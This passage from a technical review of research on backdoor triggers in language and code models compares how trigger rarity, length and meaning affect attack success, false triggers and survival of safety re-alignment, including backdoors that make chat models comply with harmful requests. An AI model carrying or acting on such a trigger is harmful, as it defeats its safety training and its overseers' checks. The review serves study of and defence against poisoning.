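| strong | 1,681 | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| powerful | 980 | 42% | 21% | 100% |
| capable | 433 | 91% | 70% | 100% |
| vigorous | 18 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

On the simple classifiers, the attack either failed or succeeded almost perfectly, depending on the trigger word's frequency. A small recurrent network also failed almost completely with "strong" and reached 100% with the other three words. On BERT and RoBERTa, success rates were at or near the maximum for all four words. The 5% poisoning rate was too high to show whether BERT would have learned "vigorous" from less poison than "strong". The success rates move in steps of about three percentage points, which suggests a test set of only a few dozen reviews, but the trend on the Doc2Vec classifiers is too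 large to be due to sampling.

### Ninety-six words in the same line of code

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of word frequency at a much lower poisoning rate. Their trigger was again a line of dead code, and they varied only the word it would print. They used 96 ordinary six-letter words, such as "second" and "domain", each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training functions. For every word, they trained each of their three code models on 10,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned. They chose a batch size of 4 to keep the ASR moderate, so that differences between words would be visible.

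| | CodeT5 | CodeT5+ | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and ASR | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Share of the variation in ASR that frequency accounts for | 5% | 1% | 16% |

The second row is the square of the first. Rarer words tended to give a higher ASR on all three models, and the correlation was statistically significant on CodeT5 and PLBART. On CodeT5+, every word had an ASR above 88%, so there was little variation to explain. Even on PLBART, a linear effect of frequency explained only about one-sixth of the variation in ASR between words.

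The design of the experiment makes a weak correlation likely. The word frequencies span only a factor of ten, and the rest of the line stayed the same and would almost never appear in clean code, so the trigger was rare whichever word it contained. This rarity also explains how 10 poisoned examples could be enough for words that appeared in 10 to 100 clean ones. No clean function had the attacker's sentence as its summary, so the counting model would have required nine poisoned examples per clean one, or 90 to 900.

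Wang and colleagues then tried six tokens that were absent from the training data, all Greek letters or emojis. The ASR was above the mean in 17 of the 18 runs, which is the clearest sign in the experiment that unseen tokens help. However, the researchers had limited the other 96 words to six lowercase letters so that unusual text would not affect the results. Greek letters and emojis differ from those words in appearance and in how the model splits them into tokens, so their advantage may not come from frequency alone.

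### Frequency at high poisoning rates

In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues inserted words of widely different frequencies into reviews from three datasets. Nearly all the words reached an ASR of almost 100%, and the rarer ones did slightly better. By default, however, the training sets included a poisoned copy of every clean text, so half the data was poisoned. One would expect small differences between words at that rate.

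A grammatical trigger in the same paper shows that frequency can matter even then. Chen and colleagues put a sentence in each poisoned text into the future perfect continuous ("will have been losing"), an unusual tense, and achieved an ASR of almost 100% on IMDb. When they used the present perfect ("has lost"), ASR and clean accuracy both fell by about 10 percentage points. The present perfect appears in 44% of IMDb reviews but only 5.3% of texts in SST-5, a set of single sentences from film reviews. On SST-5, the same change lowered ASR by only half a percentage point.

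The counting model fits this result fairly well. With one poisoned copy for each clean IMDb review, about 85% of the texts containing the present perfect have the target label. For SST-5, which has five labels instead of two, the figure is about 96%. The classifiers also differed, with a recurrent network for IMDb and BERT for SST-5, so some of the gap in results may be due to BERT being the stronger model.

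### Accidental activation

Rarity has a more direct effect on precision. An emoji that users never type won't activate the backdoor by accident, but a common word can. Suppose a word occurs in 5% of ordinary inputs, and the backdoor responds to 95% of the inputs that contain it. The target behaviour then appears on at least 4.75% of ordinary inputs. These inputs do contain the trigger, but they count as false triggers on a normal clean test set because nobody inserted the word on purpose.

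If a model trained on a common trigger word responds whenever the word appears, it misbehaves on many ordinary inputs, but if it learns from the clean examples to ignore the word, the attack success rate (ASR) falls. It can avoid both problems only by using something else that distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones, such as the word's position.

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) found the same problem with an attack that edits a model's parameters directly instead of poisoning its training data. The short, uncommon strings "cf" and "ek" gave a high ASR and few false triggers. With the common word "here", the target behaviour appeared very often on inputs without an inserted trigger.

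Within the narrow range of frequencies that Wang and colleagues studied, the evidence is less clear. They expected rarer words to have lower false trigger rates and state this as a finding, but the correlations they report between frequency and false trigger rate are negative (−0.25, −0.14 and −0.16), which means that rarer words had slightly more false triggers. Only the result for CodeT5 was statistically significant, and the other two models had average false trigger rates below 0.01%, so there were very few false triggers to compare. The results for unseen tokens support the claim better. Sixteen of the 18 runs had no false triggers, and the other two each had one in 10,000 clean functions.

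A model can fail to learn exactly which phrase should trigger the target behaviour, even when that phrase rarely occurs by chance. This happened with the medical phrases that Lai and colleagues used. Their exam-style phrases were more precise triggers and were longer, although parts of them, such as "Answer Choices", were more common. Lai and colleagues conclude that length seems to matter more than rarity, but the phrases also differed in layout and subject, so the comparison doesn't establish which property made the difference.

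### After further training

One would expect common words to make fragile triggers. If a developer fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean data, the model sees a common trigger word again and again without the target behaviour, and should gradually unlearn the connection. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tested this expectation and found that it did not hold. (They are a different group from the Shen and colleagues who proposed the ASR difference.)

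Researchers planted backdoors in BERT before fine-tuning. At that stage there are no labels to target, so they trained the model to produce a fixed internal output whenever a trigger was present. After a developer fine-tunes the model as a classifier, this output leads to one of the classifier's labels.

Shen and colleagues did not use ASR as their main measure, because a single trigger word may have no effect in a long email, while several may overwhelm a short message. Instead, they counted how many times they had to insert the trigger into a text before the predicted label changed:

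E = smallest number of insertions that changes the label

E is the number of times a trigger must be inserted before it works, so a higher E means a weaker trigger. Nine trigger words were planted in one model, which was then fine-tuned on 8,000 clean Amazon reviews, and each word's E was averaged over the test reviews.

| Trigger | Occurrences in the 8,000 reviews | Average E |
|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.72 |
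| of | 15,937 | 2.81 |
| that | 8,055 | 4.29 |
| one | 3,959 | 4.13 |
| had | 2,040 | 2.52 |
| way | 1,022 | 2.52 |
| going | 512 | 2.69 |
| already | 256 | 3.16 |
| useful | 128 | 3.46 |

The most common word was the strongest trigger and the least common was one of the weakest, but there was no steady trend in between. The pattern was different in a second model with nine other triggers, where "great" needed 8.4 insertions and "bad" 14.8, compared with 2.1 to 4.3 for the neutral words "can", "have" and "one". Shen and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise sentiment changes how the model processes "great" and "bad", but has little effect on how it processes "the", because that word doesn't indicate whether a review is favourable. The less common sentiment words needed fewer insertions, with 3.2 for "best" and 2.6 for "disappointed".

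The result for "the" is less surprising given how often the word already appears in the reviews. The 8,000 reviews contain about five instances each, and E counts only those the researchers added, so a review that changes label after two insertions may contain seven in total. Shen and colleagues found that a few instances of "the" in a normal text had no effect, and that the backdoor responded only above a certain number. They had inserted each trigger five times per text when planting the backdoors, so the model seems to have learned an unusually large number of "the"s as the trigger, which is a rare pattern even though "the" is the most common word in the table.

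The comparison has other weaknesses. All nine triggers shared one model, and each had a different internal output. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues found that this output affected E more than the choice of word did. The fine-tuning was also fairly light. When they varied the amount of fine-tuning data for another set of triggers, most remained about as strong until it reached 128,000 reviews, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. However, "one", the only word in both models, had nearly the same E in each (4.13 and 4.28), which is somewhat reassuring.

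*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion with a similar attack. It compared triggers that appeared in the fine-tuning data with triggers that did not, and divided the second group by how similar the model's numerical representations of them were to those of words in the data. Triggers that appeared in the data had a much lower average ASR than the others, below 20% on a set of spam emails. The less a trigger resembled anything in the data, the better and more consistently it survived fine-tuning.

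The two studies are partly compatible because they made different comparisons. Every word in the table above appeared at least 128 times in the fine-tuning data, so Shen and colleagues compared common words with less common ones, whereas *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* compared words that were present with words that were absent. Other results from Shen and colleagues also hint at an advantage for unfamiliar words. On the same Amazon task, the average E was 2.40 for nine obscure words such as "solipsism" and 2.15 for nine short strings such as "uw", compared with 3.03 for the nine words in the table. These figures come from three different models, so the gap is only suggestive.

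Whether a backdoor survives later training can depend more on the outputs paired with its trigger in the new data than on how often the trigger appears. In the translation study, a backdoor from pretraining survived poorly when the fine-tuning data included correct translations of the trigger phrase. In distillation, where a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, the presence of trigger words in the data can instead help the backdoor persist. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that a backdoor passed to the student more reliably when the individual words of its trigger were common in the text used for distillation. The student learns from the backdoored teacher's outputs, so it has more chances to learn the link between the trigger and the backdoor behavior when the trigger words appear more often, and none when the trigger never appears.

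### How much an unfamiliar form helps

An out-of-distribution trigger helps most with precision, because ordinary inputs almost never activate it by accident. It also reduces the amount of poisoned data needed, but most of this reduction comes from avoiding common words, and a word found in one example in a thousand works nearly as well as an unseen one. It has very little effect on final ASR when a capable model has plenty of poisoned examples. It helps the backdoor persist if later training would otherwise teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is present, but hinders persistence if the backdoor has to pass to a student model.

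A trigger can be a combination of common words, as long as the combination doesn't appear in clean data. Rare words tend to attract a defender's attention, because nearly every example that contains one has the same label.

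## One token or many

A phrase made of common words can be as rare as a strange string, but it is also longer, and length may have its own effects. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common view that single words succeed more often as triggers, while sentences are harder to notice. In experiments that varied trigger length, however, length made no clear difference when researchers used a lot of poisoned data. It did matter when they used little, or when developers later tried to train the backdoor away.

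### More to learn from, more to recognise

Wang and colleagues, who studied code models, expected longer triggers to work better because each extra token gives the model another feature to associate with the target behaviour. A larger patch might work better against an image classifier for the same reason. But a model that reacts only to the complete trigger has to recognise every part of it, and a longer trigger has more parts.

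A simple calculation shows how far apart these two effects could be. Suppose a model detects each of a trigger's n tokens with probability q, independently of the others. Then:

chance of a reaction if any one token is enough = 1 − (1 − q)^n

chance of a reaction if every token is required = q^n

If q is 50%, a one-token trigger works half the time under either rule. A ten-token trigger works 99.9% of the time if any token is enough, and 0.1% of the time if all ten are required. The training data influence which rule the model learns. If the tokens are rare in clean examples, a model that reacts to any one of them makes almost no mistakes in training. If they are common, the clean examples teach the model to ignore them individually, and only the combination remains a signal.

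Real models, however, do not detect tokens independently. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT before fine-tuning, using triggers that included "uw", which BERT splits into the tokens "u" and "w". They then examined attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from the others. In the upper layers, the special token that BERT uses for classification attended strongly to "u" and very little to "w", but "u" alone never activated the backdoor, however many times the researchers inserted it. In the first three layers, "u" attended to "w", which suggests that the model had combined the pair into a single feature before the upper layers used it. If so, a nine-token trigger need not be much harder to recognise than a single token.

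Longer triggers also tend to be rarer, so the effects of length and rarity are easy to confuse. If two unrelated words each occur in 1% of texts, about 0.01% of texts contain both, and fewer contain them side by side. Adding the second word therefore makes the trigger at least a hundred times rarer. Under the counting model for rarity, the attack would then need less poisoned data. Once a phrase is absent from the clean data, extra words cannot make it any rarer, so any further benefit from length needs another explanation.

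### Words of one to nine tokens

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of trigger length using nine English words that BERT splits into one to nine tokens. They planted all nine triggers in one model, fine-tuned it on clean Amazon reviews or on tweets, and again measured E, the number of insertions needed to change the predicted label. A lower E means a stronger trigger.

| Tokens | Word | E on reviews | E on tweets |
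|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | instrumentalist | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 2 | arcane | 1.91 | 2.97 |
| 3 | linchpin | 2.20 | 1.62 |
| 4 | psychotomimetic | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| 5 | omphaloskepsis | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 6 | embourgeoisement | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| 7 | xenotransplantation | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 8 | antidisestablishmentarianism | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 9 | floccinaucinihilipilification | 1.94 | 2.90 |

The strongest triggers had four and eight tokens on the reviews, and one and eight tokens on the tweets. The rank correlation between trigger length and E is 0.00 for the reviews and −0.06 for the tweets, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

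Two other sets of triggers in the same study gave opposite results on length. Among nine meaningless strings, the three that BERT reads as one token needed 3.2 insertions on average to change the label of a tweet, compared with 1.4 for strings of two or three tokens. The difference on the reviews was small. Among nine titles of novels, two-word titles such as "Don Quixote" needed fewer insertions (1.6 on the reviews and 1.2 on the tweets) than longer ones such as "Pride and Prejudice" (2.1 and 2.0). Neither result is strong evidence about length, because these groups have only three to six members each and all the longer titles contain very common words such as "the" or "and".

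In the main experiment, Shen and colleagues used 20,000 poisoned texts for each trigger. That was enough for triggers that the model learned slowly to catch up, so the table cannot show whether long triggers need fewer examples. As in their comparison of common words, each trigger also had its own internal output, which may explain some of the differences in scores. The scores seem fairly repeatable, though. In a separate model with eight other words, "linchpin" had an E of 1.98 on the reviews and 1.51 on the tweets, close to its scores in the table.

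One clear drawback of long triggers was that they were more visible. Shen and colleagues calculated how much of a text's characters the inserted triggers took up. The nine-token word took up 14% of a review and 48% of a tweet, compared with 6% and 11% for the one-token word.

### Longer lines of code

Wang and colleagues used far less poison and controlled rarity more carefully. Their trigger was again a line of dead code, which would print a list of words if it ran. They picked ten tokens at random, each found in about 1% of the training functions, and put them in a fixed order. The shortest trigger contained only the first token, the next contained the first two, and so on up to ten. They tested every length on all three code models, with 5 or 10 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000.

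Triggers of similar length did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues then compared triggers with one to five added tokens against those with six to ten. The longer group had a higher ASR, and the difference was large and statistically significant. With 5 poisoned examples, the mean ASR on CodeT5+ was 2.4% for the shorter group and 29.6% for the longer one. The false trigger rate was zero in nearly every run, regardless of length.

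Even the shortest trigger was a complete line of code with one token added, so this was not a comparison between one token and many. A single-word trigger might behave quite differently.

The surrounding line helps rule out rarity of the whole trigger as the explanation. It made even the shortest trigger very rare, so the added tokens cannot have made the trigger much rarer. But they did put more fairly uncommon tokens inside the line, and the model could have learned to react to any of them. That would be an effect of length, but it might disappear if the added tokens were very common.

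Because the order was fixed, every trigger in the longer group contained the sixth token, and none in the shorter group did. If that token was especially easy to learn, the result would look like an effect of length. Using several random orders would have shown whether it was.

Results with only 5 poisoned examples are also unstable. In the experiment on the number of training passes, the standard line printed a single word, yet its ASR on CodeT5+ was about 25% after ten passes. That is roughly ten times the average for the shorter group, apparently with the same training settings. The longer group did better on all three models and at both poison counts, so length probably helped, but the choice of words may matter about as much.

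### A phrase that was precise but less successful

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* compared short strings with a three-word phrase as triggers. The attack aims to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. It edits the model's parameters instead of poisoning data, so there is no poison count. The first column of numbers below gives the share of triggered replies that opened as if the model would comply, whether or not a harmful answer followed.

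| Trigger | Began to comply | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 56.3% | 53.5% | 2.3% |
| "ek" | 56.0% | 53.0% | 2.8% |
| "here" | 67.4% | 65.9% | 61.3% |
| "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" | 49.2% | 28.8% | 1.0% |

The phrase was the most precise of the four triggers but the least successful. Its false trigger rate was no higher than 1.4%, the rate at which the unedited model complied with the same requests without a trigger.

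With the phrase as the trigger, 49% of replies began to comply, compared with 56% for "cf" and "ek". The phrase therefore changed the opening almost as often as the short strings did, but its effect was more likely to wear off before the model gave a harmful answer, which helps to explain its low ASR. One possible reason is that the edit depends on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and a phrase of several tokens may produce a less consistent state there. None of the experiments tests this, and one phrase on one model cannot show that long phrases are weaker in general.

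### Surviving safety training

Trigger length made the most difference in an experiment on whether backdoors survive further training. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, trained three chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then tried to remove the backdoors through "re-alignment", which repeats some of the safety training that teaches a chat model to refuse. The re-alignment data consisted of 20 harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal.

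Two triggers, a list of unrelated words and a proverb, had three words each. The other two, a list of random words and a few lines of Shakespeare, were longer than the requests. The poisoned examples for all four triggers used the same 20 harmful requests. The table gives the ASR on 300 new requests before and after moderate re-alignment.

| Model | Three words | Proverb | Long word list | Shakespeare |
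|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94.7% → 2.0% | 72.3% → 1.3% | 92.3% → 76.0% | 96.3% → 92.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.3% → 7.0% | 98.3% → 0.0% | 98.7% → 52.3% | 99.0% → 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.0% → 2.3% | 83.3% → 14.7% | 91.0% → 88.7% | 96.0% → 81.7% |

Before re-alignment, the ASR of the best short trigger was within three percentage points of that of the best long one on every model. Afterwards, no short trigger had an ASR above 15%, and no long one fell below 52%. The lines of Shakespeare also kept an ASR above 80% on a second, smaller set of requests. A heavier round of re-alignment reduced their ASR on the main test set to 72% on both Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. By then, however, the two models scored 25% and 9% lower, respectively, than the original models on a test of general helpfulness.

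These triggers differed in more than length. Cao and colleagues put the short ones at the end of the request and split the long ones between the beginning and the end. They also trained the short-trigger models on more harmless conversations (600 or 1,000, compared with 400). A further experiment on Llama 2 7B separated the effects of length and position. The figures below are the average ASR for five styles of text after a light round of re-alignment.

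| Trigger length | At the start | At the end | At both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 tokens | 29.7% | 40.0% | 78.3% |
| 40–50 tokens | 33.7% | 62.3% | 93.0% |
| 60–70 tokens | 65.3% | 76.0% | 93.7% |

Longer triggers survived better in every position, so length has its own effect. Position matters about as much, since 20 to 30 tokens split between both ends survived slightly better than 60 to 70 tokens at the end.

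Cao and colleagues tested the short triggers on the same model after the same light re-alignment, so they can be included in this comparison. At the end of the request, the three unrelated words had an ASR of 42% and the proverb had an ASR of 3%. Three words could therefore survive re-alignment as well as an average trigger of 20 to 30 tokens in the same position. Much of the gap in the main experiment probably comes from position, and at the end of a request the benefit of length is clear only from about 40 tokens.

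### An explanation from activations

Cao and colleagues explain the survival of long triggers by what happens inside the model. Each layer contains artificial neurons, whose outputs are called activations. The researchers recorded the pattern of activations at the last token of three inputs: the harmful request alone, the trigger alone, and the two together. They compared these patterns using cosine similarity:

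cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are two lists of activations. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the similarities for the request and trigger together, in layer 20 of Llama 2 7B:

| Trigger | Similarity to the request alone | Similarity to the trigger alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Proverb | 0.94 | 0.49 |
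| Long word list | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Shakespeare | 0.46 | 0.84 |

A short trigger barely changes the model's activations on a request. Re-alignment trains the model to refuse when these activations occur, so it also learns to refuse requests that contain the trigger. With a long trigger, the activations mostly reflect the trigger. Nothing in the re-alignment data produces similar activations, so re-alignment has less effect on how the model responds to the trigger.

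The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation. A long trigger supplies most of the text just before the last token, so the activations at that token should resemble those for the trigger alone, whether or not this similarity is why the backdoor survives. A better test would vary the similarity while keeping the trigger's length and position fixed.

### The long trigger on newer models

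Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, tested the long-trigger attack and an ordinary backdoor on three newer models. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who compared "dormant", "innate" and "recessive".) The table gives the ASR before and after re-alignment.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor | Long trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% → 0.0% | 97.1% → 14.4% |
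| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.0% → 1.4% | 98.6% → 97.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.4% → 0.0% | 22.0% → 1.4% |

The long trigger survived re-alignment almost intact on Qwen, as the earlier results would suggest. On Llama 3.1, it did better than the ordinary backdoor but still lost most of its effect. Gemma hardly learned either backdoor, so little can be concluded about persistence from its results after re-alignment. Its ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 1.4%, which was lower than the false trigger rate of 3.4%.

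The result on Llama 3.1 is a problem for the explanation from activations, which does not account for a long trigger surviving on one model and mostly failing on another. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the similarities that Cao and colleagues used, so it is unclear whether the long trigger dominated the activations on Llama 3.1 as it had on Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the whole long-trigger attack, including its training data, so the two columns may differ in more than trigger length.

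The long trigger's advantage also depended on the defence. BEEAR looks for changes in a model's internal representations that cause unsafe behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely when those changes are present. It reduced the long trigger's ASR to 3.8% on Llama 3.1 and 7.7% on Qwen, while the ordinary backdoor kept an ASR of 58.7% on Qwen. CROW, which trains a model to keep its representations consistent from one layer to the next, had the opposite result on Llama 3.1, where the long trigger kept an ASR of 75.5% and the ordinary backdoor 7.2%. A trigger that greatly changes the activations may survive ordinary re-alignment but be easier for a method such as BEEAR to find, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

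### Amount of poison and type of further training

The ASR results are consistent with each other after accounting for the amount of poison. Wang and colleagues used 5 or 10 poisoned examples. ASR rises steeply in that range, so a trigger that is slightly easier to learn can have a much higher ASR. Cao and colleagues used 20 poisoned requests, which were enough for a high ASR with both short and long triggers. Both results would be expected if longer triggers need fewer poisoned examples (a lower K(t)) but have the same maximum ASR. The Gemma result, where the long trigger reached 22% and the ordinary backdoor failed, may be further evidence of this. None of these studies measured full curves of ASR against poison count for triggers of different lengths, so how many fewer examples longer triggers need is unknown.

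The evidence on precision is more consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that the long trigger had a lower false trigger rate than the ordinary backdoor on all three models, but by no more than two percentage points. On the main test set of Cao and colleagues, the Llama models with long triggers refused at least 99% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, while those with short triggers refused 91% to 97%. The inputs in these tests contained no part of the trigger, so the results do not show whether a fragment of a long trigger would activate the backdoor.

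The results on persistence are harder to reconcile, because Shen and colleagues also measured their triggers after further training and found no effect of length. The type of training probably explains part of the difference. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their model to classify reviews and tweets, which did not directly oppose the backdoor. Re-alignment trains a model to do the opposite of the target behaviour on very similar requests, so making the triggered input less like those requests does more to help the backdoor persist. Shen and colleagues also tested shorter triggers, with words of at most nine tokens, while the follow-up experiment of Cao and colleagues started at 20. Even triggers of 20 to 30 tokens had no clear advantage over three words in the same position.

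## Descriptive phrases, arbitrary strings and changing triggers

A trigger of several words usually means something, and its meaning may make it easier or harder for a model to learn. A descriptive trigger suggests a situation or a reason for the target behaviour, as "reply in German" does for a backdoor that switches language. An arbitrary trigger, such as "cf" or "table in August", has no connection to the behaviour. Both kinds can reach a high ASR with plenty of poisoned data, but it is an open question whether a trigger's meaning changes how much is needed.

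### The argument over meaning

The case for descriptive triggers is that the model already links the phrase to the behaviour, so training has less to do. Suppose that before any poisoning, a model shows the target behaviour on 10% of inputs with a descriptive phrase and on 0.01% of inputs with an arbitrary string. Training shifts these probabilities, and the natural scale for measuring the shift is log-odds:

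log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. The descriptive phrase starts at −2.2 and the arbitrary string at −9.2, so to reach 2.2, training has to raise the log-odds by 4.4 for the phrase and 11.4 for the string. If every poisoned example raised the log-odds by the same amount, the arbitrary string would need about 2.6 times as many examples.

This head start also reduces what the backdoor adds. A clean model will usually follow the instruction "reply in German", so a poisoned model with an ASR of 100% for that phrase may have learned nothing new. The ASR difference, which is the poisoned model's ASR minus the clean model's, would be close to zero.

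The argument against descriptive phrases is that their other associations compete with the one the attacker wants to teach. Wang and colleagues, who studied code models, expected rare tokens to make better triggers partly because the model only weakly associates them with other outputs. *BadChain* (2024) similarly recommends a trigger with as little connection in meaning to its context as possible. That attack puts poisoned examples in the prompt and involves no training, so it is only an analogy. Its advice also concerns the link between the trigger and the surrounding question, and a phrase could be unrelated to the question and still suggest the target behaviour.

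The two arguments are compatible because they are about different associations. Whether a phrase starts with an advantage over a meaningless string depends on whether its existing associations favour or oppose the target behaviour. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, "you are free to answer" starts with an advantage, while "this request is illegal" probably starts with a disadvantage.

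A model may also learn a trigger without relying much on its existing associations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a property such as language from a model's internal activations. In the middle and late layers, the probes still identified the triggered text as English, so the backdoor's signal seems to travel separately from the model's ordinary representation of language. Competing associations may therefore interfere less than expected. The experiment did not include a descriptive trigger, so it cannot show whether one would have needed less poisoned data.

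### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test has to give both triggers the same length, rarity and poison count, and the count must be low enough to avoid saturation. The target behaviour should be the same as well. Even then, one phrase may be easier to learn for some unrelated reason, which a crossed design can remove. Suppose trigger A is "Munich office", which hints at German, and trigger B is "urgent notice", which hints at capital letters. Behaviour 1 is replying in German and behaviour 2 is replying in capitals. A researcher would train all four combinations and calculate:

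effect of meaning = ½ × [(A1 + B2) − (A2 + B1)]

A1 is the ASR difference for trigger A with behaviour 1, and so on. If trigger A is easier to learn in general, A1 and A2 both rise and the effect cancels out. Any difference in difficulty between the behaviours also cancels out.

None of the experiments in this section uses such a design. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied word-based triggers separately from meaning-based ones. Hughes and colleagues come closest, finding that "pls" worked better for harmful requests and names for Joe Biden worked better for negative tone on one model. Meaning could explain this, since "pls" suggests granting a request and a politician's name often appears near criticism. But the difference could also arise because the names varied from example to example and "pls" did not.

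*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) used two descriptive triggers: a tag indicating that the model was in deployment and a statement of the current year. Either could give the model a reason to behave differently. However, each trigger was paired with a different target behaviour, and neither was tested with the other's. Any difference in attack success rate could therefore come from the behaviour, so the study cannot show which trigger was easier to learn.

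A description in the prompt can also become a trigger by accident. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave more widely. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that described the assistant as malicious. After training, the wider misbehaviour was very rare without such a prompt, but it returned with "You are evil" and, to some extent, with prompts that only mentioned writing code.

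This does not happen on every model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 then showed notable misalignment only when a prompt resembled that educational context, and GPT-4o showed almost none (0.3%) even on those prompts.

A meaningful trigger does not always work through the meaning of the whole sentence. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models an invented token that stood for a context in which misbehaviour was expected. The models often still misbehaved when the prompt containing the token was negated, although the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs. They seem to have reacted more to the token's presence than to the sentence's meaning.

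### Four triggers for the same wrong answer

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) compared four very different triggers on one task. They fine-tuned a model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the target behaviour was to choose option A whether or not it was correct. They poisoned 5% of the training data, or 1,000 of 20,000 examples, using 250 questions repeated four times each. They also checked how often each trigger remained after another language model paraphrased the poisoned questions.

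| Trigger | ASR | Still present after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Question about AI | 99.2% | At least 99.6% |
| Option letters in parentheses | 89.4% | 100% |
| Rare tokens | Between 86.4% and 99.2% | 0% |
| Invisible zero-width characters | 86.4% | At most 0.8% |

All four triggers worked, which fits the claim that almost any trigger can succeed. A semantic trigger, the topic of AI, worked best, but this does not support the argument for descriptive triggers, because nothing about AI suggests choosing option A. The questions about AI may also have differed from the others in difficulty or wording, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that were already about AI, whereas they inserted the other triggers by adding to or changing ordinary questions.

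Wu and colleagues trained each configuration once, so part of the 13-point range may be due to chance. How they prepared the poisoned examples mattered at least as much. When they replaced the four copies of each question with four paraphrases, the ASR of the parentheses rose from 89.4% to 99.4%, almost matching the AI topic's 99.6%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, paraphrasing raised the ASR of the parentheses from 56.2% to more than 92%.

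When the trigger is a topic, the poisoned examples may need to be particularly varied. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model to label any tweet-like text about AI as negative. The ASR was at least 99% with 100 poisoned examples from a large independent set, but below 8% with 200 examples made by repeating or paraphrasing 50 texts. They suggest that the smaller set covered too narrow a range of AI topics. For semantic triggers, the number of poisoned examples can therefore be misleading unless the number of distinct examples is also given.

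The triggers differ much more clearly in the paraphrasing results. A developer who rewrites training data before using it would remove the rare tokens and almost all the invisible characters, because neither contributes to the meaning of a question, but would leave the topic and the answer format in place.

### Comments and structural changes in code

A July 2026 experiment on a small code model found a larger gap in ASR. Researchers fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter CodeGen on 17,715 Python functions and tried to make it insert a malicious line whenever a trigger was present. Three triggers were comments like those programmers leave for each other. The other five were structural changes, such as renaming a variable, writing a number as a sum or adding code that never runs. The table gives the average ASR when one model learned all the triggers of one type, and when separate models each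 learned one structural trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Comments together | Structural triggers together | Structural triggers separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 (1%) | 82.8% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 885 (5%) | 90.7% | 31.0% | 52.1% |
| 1,771 (10%) | 90.7% | 47.0% | 70.5% |
| 3,543 (20%) | 90.8% | 71.2% | 83.1% |

The comparison in the first two columns of results is unfair to the structural triggers, because five of them shared as many poisoned examples as three comments did. But when each model learned only one trigger, from 885 poisoned examples, comments still had a higher ASR (88.5% to 95%) than structural triggers (40% to 66.5%). Comments were also more precise. In the models that learned several triggers from 885 poisoned examples, the false trigger rate was 2% for comments and 17.5% for structural triggers.

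The result is not evidence that meaning helps, although the researchers called the comments "semantic" triggers. Each comment was a fixed string. None suggested malicious code, and one indicated that the function had passed a security review. The comments differed from the structural changes in several other ways, including that their tokens appeared on average about a third as often in the training data.

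Whether the trigger was fixed does not explain the gap either. Two of the structural triggers were fixed pieces of code that did not change what the function did. With 885 examples, one reached 66.5%, the highest result, and the other 40.5%, almost the lowest. Wang and colleagues obtained an ASR above 95% from a similar fixed line with far fewer examples. However, their models had to write one particular sentence as a summary, which may be easier to learn than inserting a malicious line into a function.

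### Triggers that change from one example to the next

A fixed trigger puts the same tokens in every poisoned example. With a changing trigger, the model has to learn what the poisoned examples have in common and the clean ones lack. Wang and colleagues therefore expected fixed triggers to rank first, triggers generated by rules second, and comments newly written for each function last, and they found this ranking below saturation.

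The gap could be very large when very few examples were poisoned. With 5, the fixed line of dead code had an ASR of over 30% on CodeT5, while the model-written comments stayed below 0.4%.

The rule-generated trigger shows how much a model can learn from the parts that stay the same. Its rules chose between two programming keywords, 101 numbers and four messages, which makes 2 × 101 × 4 = 808 possible versions. If a training set contains 10 poisoned examples, the chance that a new test trigger exactly matches one of them is:

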